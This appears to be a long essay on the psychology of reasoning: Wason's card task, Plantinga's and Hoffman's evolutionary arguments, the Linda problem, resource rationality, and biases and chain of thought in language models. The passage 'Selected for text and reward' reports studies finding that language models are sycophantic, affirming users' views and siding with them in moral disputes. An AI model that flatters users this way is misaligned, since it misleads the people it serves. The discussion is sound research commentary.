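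The first two experiments each had 24 Harvard undergraduates, who solved one puzzle of each kind. When the rule was a social exchange, 75 percent chose correctly in the first experiment and 71 percent in the second, compared with 21 percent and 25 percent when the rule was a description. When the description was a familiar one, about how people travel to a city, only 46 percent and 38 percent chose correctly.

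Cosmides then reversed the rules, for example to "If a man has a tattoo on his face, then he eats cassava root." Logic now requires checking the tattooed man and the man who is not eating cassava. Most students (67 percent in one experiment and 75 percent in another) chose the man without a tattoo and the man eating cassava. Neither can break the reversed rule, but either might be cheating by eating cassava without a tattoo. Only one of 48 students gave the logically correct answer. The ability that had looked like logic in the earlier experiments led most students to a logically wrong answer here. Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010) write in *Adaptive specializations, social exchange, and the evolution of human intelligence* that evolved inferences can work well on the problems they evolved to solve and be invalid or even harmful elsewhere.

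Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995) doubted that the puzzle measures reasoning at all. They argued that people interpret the rule like a remark in conversation, work out what would make it worth saying, and check the cards that bear on that. If someone proposes buying cheap champagne and a friend replies, "If it is real champagne, then it is expensive," the friend is denying that real champagne is ever cheap. People who take a rule as a denial will look for the thing it denies, so they will choose the right cards without any special talent for logic or for catching cheats.

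To test this, they wrote a puzzle in which the prince of an imaginary country boasts that if a person is of working age, then that person has a job. Sperber and Girotto report that 70 percent of people chose the correct cards, against 25 percent when the prince said that people over 65 have no job. Neither version involved anyone taking a benefit without meeting a requirement for it. Girotto and colleagues also found a way to make people fail on a permission rule. When a travel rule required immunisation against cholera, 62 percent chose the cards that could reveal a violation. When the rule was no longer in force, and people had to check whether misinformed travellers had obeyed it anyway, only 15 percent chose those cards.

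Cosmides and two colleagues replied that a specialised mechanism should override a general one whenever both apply. Later, Cosmides and colleagues reported that people search for violations of an exchange when these could expose someone who intends to cheat, but not when they are accidental or don't benefit the violator. This fits their theory well, but a story about deliberate cheating also changes what a reader thinks is worth checking, and the prince's boast shows that people can do very well when the story has no cheat. Oaksford and Chater (1995) argued instead, in *Information gain explains relevance which explains the selection task*, that people choose the cards they expect to be most informative. When most things are neither A nor 2, choosing A and 2 can be a sensible way to learn. Experiments with the card puzzle have not settled whether people have a special mechanism for detecting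 cheats.

In *Why do humans reason?*, Mercier and Sperber (2011) argue that reasoning evolved for producing arguments to persuade others and for judging the arguments others produce. People depend heavily on what others tell them, and liars can exploit this, so it helps to be able to ask for reasons and assess them. This view would explain why people are good at defending what they already think, since they need to do so to persuade others.

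People judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own, and Mercier (2016) uses this difference to explain why debate improves results. Suppose three people discuss the bat-and-ball problem, and two of them say 10 cents. Alone, each of those two might find a reason for that answer and stop. In the group, the third can add up the prices aloud, and the others will probably see the mistake at once.

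This theory is attractive, but success in groups is weak evidence for it. A group may do better simply because it is more likely to include someone who knows the answer, and an ability that is useful in arguments today may have evolved for planning or tracking animals. Mercier and Sperber (2019) admit they cannot fully explain why the older view that reason is a tool for solitary thinkers remains popular, though they suggest that people underestimate how well exchanging arguments works. If they are right, one person working alone is a weak performance benchmark for a machine. Their theory also gives legibility an evolutionary basis, since an argument can persuade only people who can follow it.

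### Could evolution undermine every belief?

Late in life, Charles Darwin wrote of a "horrid doubt" about whether human convictions could be trusted if they had developed from the minds of lower animals. The letter, which *You and me baby ain't nothing but mammals* quotes, asks: "Would any one trust in the convictions of a monkey's mind"? The philosopher Alvin Plantinga turned this doubt into an argument against naturalism, roughly the view that there is no God or anything like God. Merricks (2002) gives an outline in *Conditional Probability and Defeat*:

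1. If naturalism and evolution are both true, the probability that human cognitive faculties are reliable is low, or nobody can tell what it is.
2. Someone who accepts both therefore has a reason to stop trusting their own faculties.
3. Nothing removes that reason.
4. The same person therefore has a reason to doubt all their other beliefs, including naturalism.

The case for the first step is that selection acts on what animals do. Someone who runs from a lion because he thinks that is how to befriend it will survive as well as someone who runs out of fear. Law (2012), in *Naturalism, Evolution and True Belief*, replies that beliefs and behaviour may not be so separable. Perhaps a mental state counts as the belief that there is water to the south partly because it sends a thirsty creature south. If so, natural selection will favour true beliefs, because creatures with false beliefs will tend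 to go the wrong way.

Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, found serious errors in this argument and in an earlier one meant to show that naturalism and evolution are improbable given that human faculties are reliable. Plantinga (2003), in *Probability and defeaters*, conceded a mistake in the earlier argument but defended the main one.

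The first step also treats all human faculties alike. People could be reliable about nearby water but unreliable about the ultimate nature of the universe, since being right about that made no difference to anyone's survival. Plantinga could limit his argument to this narrower doubt, because naturalism is a theory about the universe. But the doubt would then apply to rival theories too, and it would not extend to everyday beliefs about lions and water.

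Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist, argues that the problem affects even what people see. He compares perception to a computer desktop. As Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010) explain, icons are useful because they hide the computer's complexity, and their colours and shapes generally do not resemble anything inside it. A small example shows how perception of this kind could win. Four types of pool, all equally common, contain different amounts of salt, and an animal needs a moderate amount. Its eyes can send only two signals:

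| Salt level | Value to the animal | Signal tuned to truth | Signal tuned to fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Low | Bad |
| 2 | 6 | Low | Good |
| 3 | 6 | High | Good |
| 4 | 1 | High | Bad |

Suppose the animal must choose between two pools. "Low" and "high" pools are both worth 3.5 on average, so signals tuned to truth don't help it choose, and it averages 3.5. With signals tuned to fitness, it gets 6 unless both pools are bad, which happens one time in four, so it averages 4.75. *Does Evolution Favor True Perceptions?*, by Hoffman, Singh and Mark, describes computer simulations in which strategies tuned to fitness can drive accurate ones to extinction. Prakash, Stephens and colleagues (2017) proved in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* that a strategy that maximises expected fitness, without estimating the true state of the world, does consistently better than one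 that estimates it, and that its advantage grows with the number of possible perceptions.

These results depend heavily on how the competition is set up. Suppose the animal falls ill and needs as little salt as possible, so that levels 1 and 2 are worth 6 and levels 3 and 4 are worth 1. Then "low" and "high" bring in 4.75, and "good" and "bad" bring in 3.5. Hoffman and Singh (2012) separate fitness from truth partly because fitness depends on the organism, its condition and its actions as well as on the world. But the same dependence gives an animal with changing needs a reason to keep track of how much salt there really is.

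The losing strategy in the theorem is also an odd way to represent truth, because it picks the most probable state of the world and then acts as if that state were certain. An impala using this strategy would treat a 98 percent probability that there was no lion as a certainty, and stay where it was. The winning strategy weighs every possible state by its probability and its payoff, as an impala with accurate probabilities would. So the theorem gives a good reason not to ignore uncertainty, but it does not show that accurate beliefs are a disadvantage.

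Both arguments also undermine the reasoning that supports them. Plantinga welcomes this, because he wants to show that believing in evolution and naturalism together is self-defeating. It is more awkward for Hoffman because, although his theorem is mathematics and does not rely on eyesight, biologists learned about natural selection by looking at fossils and animals. Hoffman can reply that he is only showing what follows if perception does aim at truth. A contradiction would then show that at least one of his assumptions is false, but that could be the evolutionary theory in his premises.

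### Where the doubt applies

Males of one kind of beetle try to mate with beer bottles because, as Shermer (2015) explains, the bottles are large, shiny, brown and dimpled, like the females. Hoffman uses cases like this to argue that the senses do not show the truth, but these features were presumably a reliable way to find a female until people started throwing away bottles.

Human intuition may fail in the same way. Cosmides and colleagues note that the world seems flat and motionless, and that objects seem solid. These impressions are adequate for walking and throwing stones, but they mislead people about planets and atoms. Judgements that evolved for survival can still be reliable, since selection should favour accuracy where mistakes harmed human ancestors. Even then, some bias may remain. Haselton and Nettle report that men and women agreed closely about which dating behaviours showed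 more sexual interest, with correlations above 0.90, but men overestimated women's interest overall.

The doubt is strongest for problems unlike any our ancestors faced, when nothing else has corrected people's answers. Our ancestors never had to compare recovery rates among hundreds of treated and untreated patients, so it would be unwise to trust a first impression of such figures. But people did discover that the Earth moves, with the help of instruments, written calculation and centuries of argument. This discovery is a problem for anyone who dismisses human science because of how human brains evolved. It also weakens Cohen's case for treating untutored intuition as the evidence for a theory of good reasoning, because the discovery owed much to methods that correct intuition.

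### Selected for text and reward

Machine training also selects for something other than truth. If enough people write that the ball costs 10 cents, a model that predicts text well will assign a high probability to 10 cents. Rewards based on people's ratings depend on what those people like. Rewards from a program that checks answers, as in DeepSeek's mathematics training, do depend on correctness, probably more directly than survival did. Anyone who rejects human reasoning merely because it was selected for survival should also reject machine reasoning because it was selected for prediction and reward. Origin alone does not justify rejecting either, but it suggests where to look for errors in both.

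*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically how training on human preferences can increase sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. This happens when agreeable answers make up a larger share of the high-reward answers than of all the answers the model would give. Suppose a user suggests that the ball costs 10 cents, and 6 of a model's 16 replies agree. If 3 of the 4 highest-reward replies agree, training will push the model towards agreeing.

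However, reward may not be the main cause of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) presents evidence that sycophancy arises mostly in the earlier stages, when models learn to predict text and then to imitate example answers, and that preference training plays a secondary role. Both findings can be true, because a later stage can amplify sycophancy that began earlier. Perhaps models pick up some of it from the ordinary politeness of human writing. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work on 17 models in which training for reasoning made them more resistant to sycophancy, which would make sense if such training rewards correct answers.

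Developers can change what they reward and retrain a model, which nobody can do with human evolution. But they can reward correctness only where they can check it, and in moral disputes a model may have little to learn from except people's approval. The same paper reports that 11 models protected users' self-image more often than people did, by an average of 45 percentage points, and supported whichever side the user took in 48 percent of moral conflicts.

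## Human biases, limited resources and what machines inherit

People also reason badly because their memory and time are limited. Someone who tries to multiply two six-digit numbers without paper usually fails because they can't hold all the digits in their head. Some cognitive biases may be a side effect of coping with these limits. A machine with different limits wouldn't need to have the same biases, but it might still pick them up from human text.

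### Four chunks and ten bits a second

Working memory holds the information a person is using, such as the digits to carry in a sum. In 1956, George Miller summarised evidence that people can hold about seven chunks. A chunk is whatever someone treats as a single unit, so the letters F, B, I, C, I and A may be six chunks to a child and two to an American adult. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, collected evidence for a lower limit of three to five chunks and noted that Miller had meant seven partly as a rhetorical device. Psychologists still debate how to define and measure the limit. According to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, many think people have a fixed amount of attention that can keep only a few chunks active, while others think there are several specialised stores.

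The limit on working memory explains failures at long multiplication better than it explains errors on the bat-and-ball problem. To check an answer of 10 cents, a person has to remember only the total, the difference and the two prices, which is about four chunks. Most adults could manage that, so those who say 10 cents have probably not run out of memory. They may not think the check is worth the effort.

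People are also slow. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A fast typist types 120 words a minute, or two words a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

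People take in information at a similar rate, so slow fingers are not the whole explanation. In one record-breaking blindfolded solve of a Rubik's cube, the competitor first studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so the competitor took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits a second. Other tasks in Zheng and Meister's survey range from about 5 bits a second, for memorising strings of zeros and ones, to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. The colour-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, roughly 100 million times these rates, and Zheng and Meister regard the gap as largely unexplained.

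*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the figure of 10 bits counts only differences that change the outcome of a task. Pressing another key counts, but pressing the same key harder does not. The figure therefore measures how fast people choose between outcomes and leaves out the computation their brains perform to choose. By the same calculation, a program that wrote 100 words a second would score 500 bits a second, even if it wrote nonsense.

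### Checking 138 beliefs

Some tasks are too large for any reasoner. Philosophers often require a rational person's beliefs to be consistent. One way to check this is with a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false for a set of statements. The table has four lines for two independent statements, eight for three, and 2ⁿ for *n*.

Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, imagined an ideal computer that checks one line of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton, or about 3 × 10^23 lines a second. If the computer had started at the beginning of the universe, which Cherniak put at 20 billion years ago, it would have checked fewer than 2 × 10^41 lines. A truth table for 138 independent statements has more than 3 × 10^41 lines. Cherniak's rough estimate of what one person knows, remembers and wants was 2.3 million items.

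Cherniak used this calculation against theories of interpretation, including Davidson's, that in his view treat people as perfectly consistent. It does not count against the weaker claim that an interpreter must find a speaker mostly consistent. But it does show that nobody can be blamed for failing to check all their beliefs against one another.

Machines can't use truth tables for large sets of statements either. A computer a million times faster than Cherniak's could handle only about 20 more statements, because 2^20 is about a million. Programmers have much better methods, which often work on large problems, but no known method is fast in every case. Alonzo Church proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can always determine whether a conclusion follows in the richer logic that includes "all" and "some". Machines therefore need shortcuts, as people do, though they may need different ones.

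### Linda the bank teller

The best-known example of a human shortcut going wrong is a question about a woman called Linda. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described her as 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.

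Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second statement cannot be more probable than the first. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 women like Linda are bank tellers. Even if 19 of those are feminists, 19 is fewer than 20. In general, P(A and B) can never be greater than P(A), and judging otherwise is called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman tried several ways of getting people to avoid it:

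| Task | Respondents | Committed the fallacy |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate how likely each statement is | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| Rate them, with "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" added to "bank teller" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on for a $10 prize | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate how likely each statement is | 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses | 36% |

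Tversky and Kahneman explained the fallacy by a shortcut they called representativeness, in which people judge how probable something is by how well it matches their idea of a typical case. Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller. The shortcut is often useful, since typical things tend to be common, but adding detail to a description can make it a better match without ever making it more probable.

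Explaining the rule did not always help. When Tversky and Kahneman showed another 58 students an argument for each answer, 65 percent preferred the argument from resemblance. Doctors made the same kind of mistake about patients' symptoms 91 percent of the time on average. A group of doctors who later discussed their answers seemed surprised and dismayed. Students were often less troubled, including one who accepted the rule but said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

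That student may have had a point. Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, argued that many supposed fallacies come from how experimenters word their questions. Collins traces the dispute in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, from Gigerenzer's 1991 paper *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* to a heated exchange in 1996. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) note in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* that "probable" can also mean "plausible" or "credible". If the experimenter means mathematical probability, the description of Linda is irrelevant, because the answer is the same whoever she is. People expect to be told things for a reason, so they choose a meaning that makes the description matter. Sperber and colleagues explained answers to the card puzzle similarly.

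Hertwig and Gigerenzer tested this by asking 18 students in Munich to rank the statements and then explain "probability" to an imaginary person who didn't know the word. Fifteen committed the fallacy, and only 7 of the students' 39 explanations were mathematical. In another experiment, some students first rated how typical Linda was of each group, which gave them a use for the description. This reduced the rate of the fallacy from 88 to 59 percent, and from 82 to 27 percent among students who thought aloud. Hertwig and Gigerenzer could not explain why the reduction was so much larger when students thought aloud.

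Asking people to estimate numbers reduced the fallacy most. When Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked 20 students to estimate how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers, nobody committed the fallacy. Across the studies they reviewed, the median fallacy rate was 87 percent when people ranked probabilities and 17 percent when they estimated frequencies. However, one of these studies found almost no improvement, with rates of 85 percent for probabilities and 81 percent for frequencies. Nearly half of the 70-point difference between the medians also seems to come from estimating instead of ranking, whether the question asks about probabilities or frequencies.

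Tversky and Kahneman had found the same effect in a question about a health survey, where frequencies reduced the rate of the fallacy from 58 to 25 percent. They thought that picturing a number of people helps respondents see that one group contains the other. They believed that people who fail the ordinary version have made a mistake, whereas Hertwig and Gigerenzer think most of them have given a sensible answer to a different question.

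Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments is difficult for Hertwig and Gigerenzer to explain, because it did not mention probability. Students imagined 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones, and chose a sequence that would win them $25 if it appeared. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one, so the shorter one is the better bet. But 65 percent of the students who played for real money chose the longer one, presumably because the extra green makes it look more typical of the die. The doctors had not misunderstood their question either, because 60 of the 62 whom Tversky and Kahneman asked had realised that a patient with one symptom might have others. Ambiguity probably explains many answers about Linda, but people also commit the fallacy when they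 understand the question.

Hertwig and Gigerenzer add that some statisticians apply probability only to repeated events, and Linda is one person. Joyce's accuracy argument, which applies to single cases, weakens this reply. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.2 that Linda is a bank teller and 0.4 that she is a feminist bank teller. Changing both to 0.3 reduces the squared-error penalty whether she is a feminist bank teller (from 1.00 to 0.98), a bank teller but not a feminist (from 0.80 to 0.58), or not a bank teller (from 0.20 to 0.18).

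### Error, adaptation or economy

Psychologists disagree about what such biases reveal about people. Tversky and Kahneman treated the conjunction fallacy as a plain error. Their untrained respondents generally accepted the conjunction rule in the abstract but did not see that it should override their impression of Linda. Many psychologists describe such errors using dual process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). An error occurs when System 1 suggests a wrong answer and System 2 fails to correct it. In *Giving AI Personalities Leads to More Human-Like Reasoning*, Nighojkar, Moydinboyev and colleagues (2025) trace the theory to Kahneman and to Keith Stanovich and Richard West. They point out that people also need System 1, since nobody could walk or drive while thinking about every detail.

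Gigerenzer judges a shortcut by how well it suits the environment where people use it, an idea known as ecological rationality. A shortcut can do better than a method that uses more information. Suppose the quality of a town's restaurants has a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1, and each customer's review equals the restaurant's true quality plus a random error with a variance of 4. A diner who believes a single review has an expected squared error of 4, while one who ignores it and assumes the restaurant is average has an expected squared error of only 1. The average of *n* independent reviews has an expected squared error of 4/*n*, so believing it is better than assuming the restaurant is average only when there are more than four reviews. With a single review, the best method gives the review a weight of one fifth and the town's average a weight of four fifths,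 which reduces the error only from 1 to 0.8.

This is a good defence of some shortcuts, but it doesn't cover every bias. The diner's shortcut works because reviews are noisy and scarce. In the die game, respondents had all the information they needed and still chose a worse bet. Gigerenzer could reply that people rarely meet such games outside a laboratory. Even if that's true, a shortcut that is well adapted to ordinary life still produces an error in the game.

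A different defence of human reasoning is that thinking takes time and effort. Herbert Simon proposed in the 1950s that people have bounded rationality, which means that they cannot search every option, so they settle for one that is good enough. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed this idea into resource-rational analysis, which looks for the best possible use of limited time, memory and computation. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) thinks this analysis resolves the paradox that psychologists find people disappointingly irrational while computer scientists admire how many different problems people can solve with one brain. Both could be right if people have to make mistakes to save effort.

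Classical decision theory tells a person to choose the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Griffiths instead evaluates the computation, *c*, that leads to the action:

value of *c* = expected utility of the action that looks best after *c* − cost of *c*

The person should choose the computation with the highest value. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. If more thought would raise the chance of being right from 70 to 78.4 percent, it is worth doing only if the time and effort it takes are worth less than 0.084 on the same scale.

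A resource-rational procedure can still give wrong answers. Someone who saves effort by saying 10 cents is wrong about the ball, even if checking every price would be a waste of time. Resource rationality therefore adds a standard for procedures, but answers should still be judged by whether they are correct. It can also excuse too much, because a theorist can make almost any behaviour look optimal by assuming that the alternatives take too much effort. A convincing explanation therefore needs an independent measure of that effort. In the Linda problem, comparing a group with a part of itself takes very little work, so the theorist would have to show that it is hard to notice when such a comparison matters.

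### Why a faster reasoner should take more samples

Suppose a person thinks a question through quickly and gets the right answer 70 percent of the time. The person could also make three attempts and go with the majority answer. If the attempts are independent and there are two possible answers, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4 percent of the time.

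However, taking three samples also takes longer. If acting on an answer takes 10 units of time and each sample takes 1, a person who takes one sample gets 0.7 right answers every 11 units, or 0.0636 per unit. With three samples, the same person gets 0.784 every 13 units, or 0.0603. Now suppose a machine is just as accurate but needs only 0.01 units for each sample:

| Samples | Chance of being right | Right answers per unit of time at 1 unit a sample | Right answers per unit of time at 0.01 units a sample |
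|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.0636 | 0.0699 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 0.0603 | 0.0782 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 0.0558 | 0.0833 |

Of these three options, one sample is best for the person and five are best for the machine. Three samples become better than one when each takes less than about 0.64 units. A machine that copied the person's habit of deciding after one sample would do worse than it could, because the habit suits a limit the machine doesn't have.

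The example assumes that a wrong answer wastes time but does no other harm. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the slow reasoner's net gain per unit is (0.7 − 0.3) ÷ 11 = 0.036 with one sample, (0.784 − 0.216) ÷ 13 = 0.044 with three and (0.837 − 0.163) ÷ 15 = 0.045 with five. Of the options in the table, five samples are then best even for the person. So the best procedure depends on the stakes as well as on speed, as it does for the impala deciding whether to run.

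### Limits that machines can escape

Griffiths traces much of human intelligence to three limits. People have little time to learn, they have one brain with fixed processing power, and they can't copy what is in one brain into another.

Because their time is limited, people have to learn from little data. Someone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not live long enough to see them. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) calculates that a person who read two books a week for 70 years would finish 7,280 books. At 100,000 words each, that is about 730 million words. According to Griffiths, GPT-3's training data contained more than 400 billion tokens, which would take a person over 5,000 years to speak aloud without stopping. People can learn from less because they start with useful assumptions about the world, called inductive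 biases. A bias in this sense need not be an error, since nobody can generalise from a few examples without one.

Limited computation makes people break problems into parts. The fastest human solvers of a Rubik's cube use about 50 moves and aim for intermediate goals, such as finishing one side. A computer can solve any cube in at most 20 moves by looking up the shortest route in a gigantic table, whereas the human method fits in a short booklet. Griffiths thinks the moves of Go programs can seem alien to expert players because the programs may choose a move for a small advantage many turns later, without any intermediate goal that a person would recognise. A process template that required such goals would make the machine imitate a way of saving computation that it may not need. People might still want the goals because they make the machine's reasoning easier to follow.

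The third limit is on communication. Because people can't transfer their experience directly, they need language, teaching and institutions such as scientific journals. Developers can copy what one program has learned into another, so programs may not need to put it into words.

*Less is More* (2025) takes a more favourable view of human limits and treats the brain's limited energy and memory as a design principle that favours simple, efficient solutions. Griffiths also thinks machines should resemble people when they face the same constraints. A space probe has limited power, must act without waiting for instructions, and can send only small amounts of data home. Cosmologists have little data however fast their computers are, and an app that adapts to a new user has to learn from a few clicks. Even a fast machine should give little weight to a restaurant's only review, because more computation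 doesn't provide more reviews.

### What models take from human text

Language models have no obvious equivalent of the four-chunk limit on human working memory, and developers train them on far more text than anyone could read. Models still show some human biases, so human limits can't be the only source of those biases. The models most likely learned them from their training text.

One example is the content effect, in which people judge an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion. "All birds can fly, penguins are birds, so penguins can fly" is valid, because the conclusion would have to be true if the premises were, but its false conclusion makes it look like bad reasoning. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, describe research by Dasgupta and colleagues in which models, like people, reasoned better about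 believable situations than about unrealistic or abstract ones. One might expect this from a system that learned to predict human text, since people write believable conclusions more often than absurd ones, whereas a shortage of working memory seems unlikely to be the only cause.

Later training can add biases too. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi report that Itzhak and colleagues studied models trained to follow instructions and to give answers that people rate highly. This training improved the models but could also introduce or strengthen three human biases: judging arguments by whether their conclusions are believable, excessively preferring certain outcomes over probable ones, and the decoy effect, in which adding a worse option changes the choice between the others.

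Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi gave seven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2, 12 tasks from psychology experiments, ten times each. The tasks included the Linda problem and Wason's card puzzle. GPT-4 did best, giving a right answer with sound reasoning 69.2 percent of the time. When the models were wrong, they usually did not make the typical human mistake. GPT-3.5 had the highest rate of human-like errors, at 21.7 percent of its answers, but twice as many of its answers were wrong in other ways, such as bad arithmetic or illogical steps. Some models reasoned correctly and then gave a different final answer. Others answered the same question correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others.

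These models are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but a weakness in the method still matters. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi classified correct, logical answers as "human-like", although most people get some of these tasks wrong. By that measure GPT-4 was the most human-like model, at 73.3 percent, almost entirely because it reasoned well. The category combines how people reason with how they would reason if they did so correctly, so a high score does not show which of the two a model resembles. The models' inconsistency is also hard to compare with human behaviour, because psychologists usually give each person such a question only once.

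Human-like errors may belong to an intermediate stage of development, because a model has to understand a question fairly well before it can make the intuitive mistakes that people make. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found that the smallest models mostly didn't make these mistakes and gave odd answers instead. The later models that Hagendorff and colleagues tested also avoided the intuitive mistakes.

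In 2025, Nighojkar and colleagues asked people and models how strongly one statement supports another, on a six-point scale from "must be false" to "must be true". They wanted the models to match the whole spread of human answers, including the mistakes. Asking each model to adopt various personalities, such as a more anxious or a more agreeable one, and combining the replies with weights fitted to the human data worked better than simply asking for an answer. Open models from the Llama and Mistral families matched people better than the GPT models did. One model with one prompt does not reproduce the differences between people, so even if it gives the most common human answer, it may be a poor model of a population.

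Nighojkar and colleagues also doubted that famous puzzles are still useful tests. When they asked GPT-4o about the bat-and-ball problem, it gave the algebra and explained what psychologists use the problem for. Changing the numbers and objects, as Hagendorff and colleagues had done, may not be enough to stop a model recognising the puzzle.

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports an October 2026 test in which an AI decision model called Jev was given an original and an edited version of a conjunction task. In each version, Jev had to choose whether it was more probable that a person had a certain occupation, or that the person had that occupation and also belonged to an activist group. Jev answered the original version correctly in all 500 runs and the edited version incorrectly in all 500. Changing the order of the options never changed its choice. In the edited version, Jev gave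 the correct option an average probability of less than 3 percent.

Jev made the same kind of mistake as people, but its pattern of answers was different. Among the students who chose between the two statements about Linda, 15 percent answered correctly, and clearer wording helped many others. Jev was always right on the original problem and always wrong on the edited one. It may have recognised the original and judged the edited version by resemblance, although the edit could have affected its answers in some other way.

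Consistent failure on one version does not prove that a model lacks the ability to compare probabilities. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out that psychologists take the conjunction fallacy to show that people use a different shortcut in certain contexts, not that they lack the ability. The same could be true of a model. But even if Jev has the ability, taking more samples would not make Jev use it. A majority vote helps only when the mistakes differ between samples, and Jev made the same mistake 500 times.

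## Whether reasoning needs words

According to Griffiths, people need language partly because they cannot copy experience directly from one brain to another. A chain of thought puts a machine's reasoning into language too. This may be a needless restriction if people form thoughts without words and use words only to communicate them. But if people think in words, a model that writes out its steps may be doing something close to human reasoning.

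### Calculating without language

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) dispute the common assumption that people reason by means of the voice many of them hear in their head. Their paper, *Language Is Primarily a Tool for Communication Rather than Thought*, reviews evidence from brain scans and from people who have lost the ability to use language.

In the scanning studies, researchers first find each volunteer's language areas, which vary slightly in location from person to person. The volunteer reads sentences and then strings of made-up words, and the researchers note which areas respond more to the sentences. Most of these areas are in the frontal and temporal lobes on the left side of the brain. When the same volunteer does arithmetic, the language areas respond weakly or not at all. Harder sums increase activity in a separate network in the frontal and parietal lobes.

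Logic is a harder test, because experimenters usually pose logic problems in words. In 2009, Monti and colleagues asked volunteers to judge inferences that depended on words such as "if", "or" and "not", and inferences that depended on grammar, as when an active sentence implies its passive version. Both tasks required reading, but only the grammatical inferences raised activity in the brain's language areas above the level produced by reading.

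A scan shows which brain areas are active during a task, but strokes provide better evidence of whether the person needs them. Some people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their ability to speak and understand language, can still do arithmetic, solve logic problems and work out what another person is thinking. In 2005, Varley and colleagues described three men with severe aphasia who could no longer use word order to tell who did what in sentences like "the boy chased the girl". The men could still subtract and divide, where order also matters (12 ÷ 3 is not 3 ÷ 12), and work out expressions with brackets.

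Many other people with aphasia do reason badly. But a stroke often damages neighbouring areas too, so their difficulties may not come from the loss of language. A few clear cases of people who calculate without language are enough to show that an adult can do it. A process template that made machines reason in sentences would therefore require something that people do not always do.

### What words add to human thought

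The three men had learned arithmetic as children, when their language was intact, so their case does not show whether anyone could learn it without words. The best evidence that language extends thought comes from people who never had the words.

The Pirahã, who live in the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact numbers. In 2008, Frank and colleagues showed Pirahã speakers a row of objects and asked them to lay out the same number of something else. They were accurate when they could pair the objects one by one, but their answers became approximate when the experimenters hid the first row. English speakers later made similar mistakes in the same tasks when they had to keep repeating speech they were hearing, which stopped them from counting in their heads.

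In 2011, Spaepen and colleagues reported on deaf adults in Nicaragua who had learned neither Spanish nor a sign language and communicated with gestures of their own. When these adults described groups of more than three objects, they often held up the wrong number of fingers. The Pirahã may simply have little use for exact numbers, but that cannot explain the Nicaraguan adults' errors, because they had jobs and used money.

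Fedorenko and colleagues can accept these findings, because they agree that language passes on knowledge and useful concepts. A word like "seven" lets someone hold an exact quantity in working memory as one chunk after the objects are gone. Language would then help people reason by helping them remember, even if other parts of the brain do the calculating. This is the most plausible reading of both sets of evidence. Written steps help a language model in a similar way.

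### Why written steps help a language model

A ball is under the first of five upside-down cups, and a long list says which cups to swap, starting with cups 1 and 4, then cups 4 and 5. Finding the ball at a glance is hard, but it's much easier to write down where the ball is after each swap, because each line depends only on the line before and one swap.

A transformer that answers immediately has to work out the answer in a single pass through its layers. Each layer can do many operations at once, but it can use only the results of the layers below it. As a rough illustration, a model with 60 layers can carry out at most about 60 operations in sequence, each depending on the one before, when it produces a token. If it writes 100 tokens and reads each one back in, the limit rises to about 6,000.

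Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) made this idea precise in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. If a widely believed conjecture is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the cup problem for lists of every length without writing steps. A transformer can solve it if the number of steps grows in proportion to the list's length. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve within the same kind of limit. These results show what transformers could do with some set of weights, but training may not find those weights.

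Many short chains of thought are a poor substitute for one long chain. *Let Me Think!* (2025) proves this for the problem of deciding whether a route connects two points in a network. One long chain can solve the problem, but doing so by combining short chains would take an impractical amount of computation. Similarly, in a shell game, a majority vote among models that each saw only the first few swaps would not find the ball.

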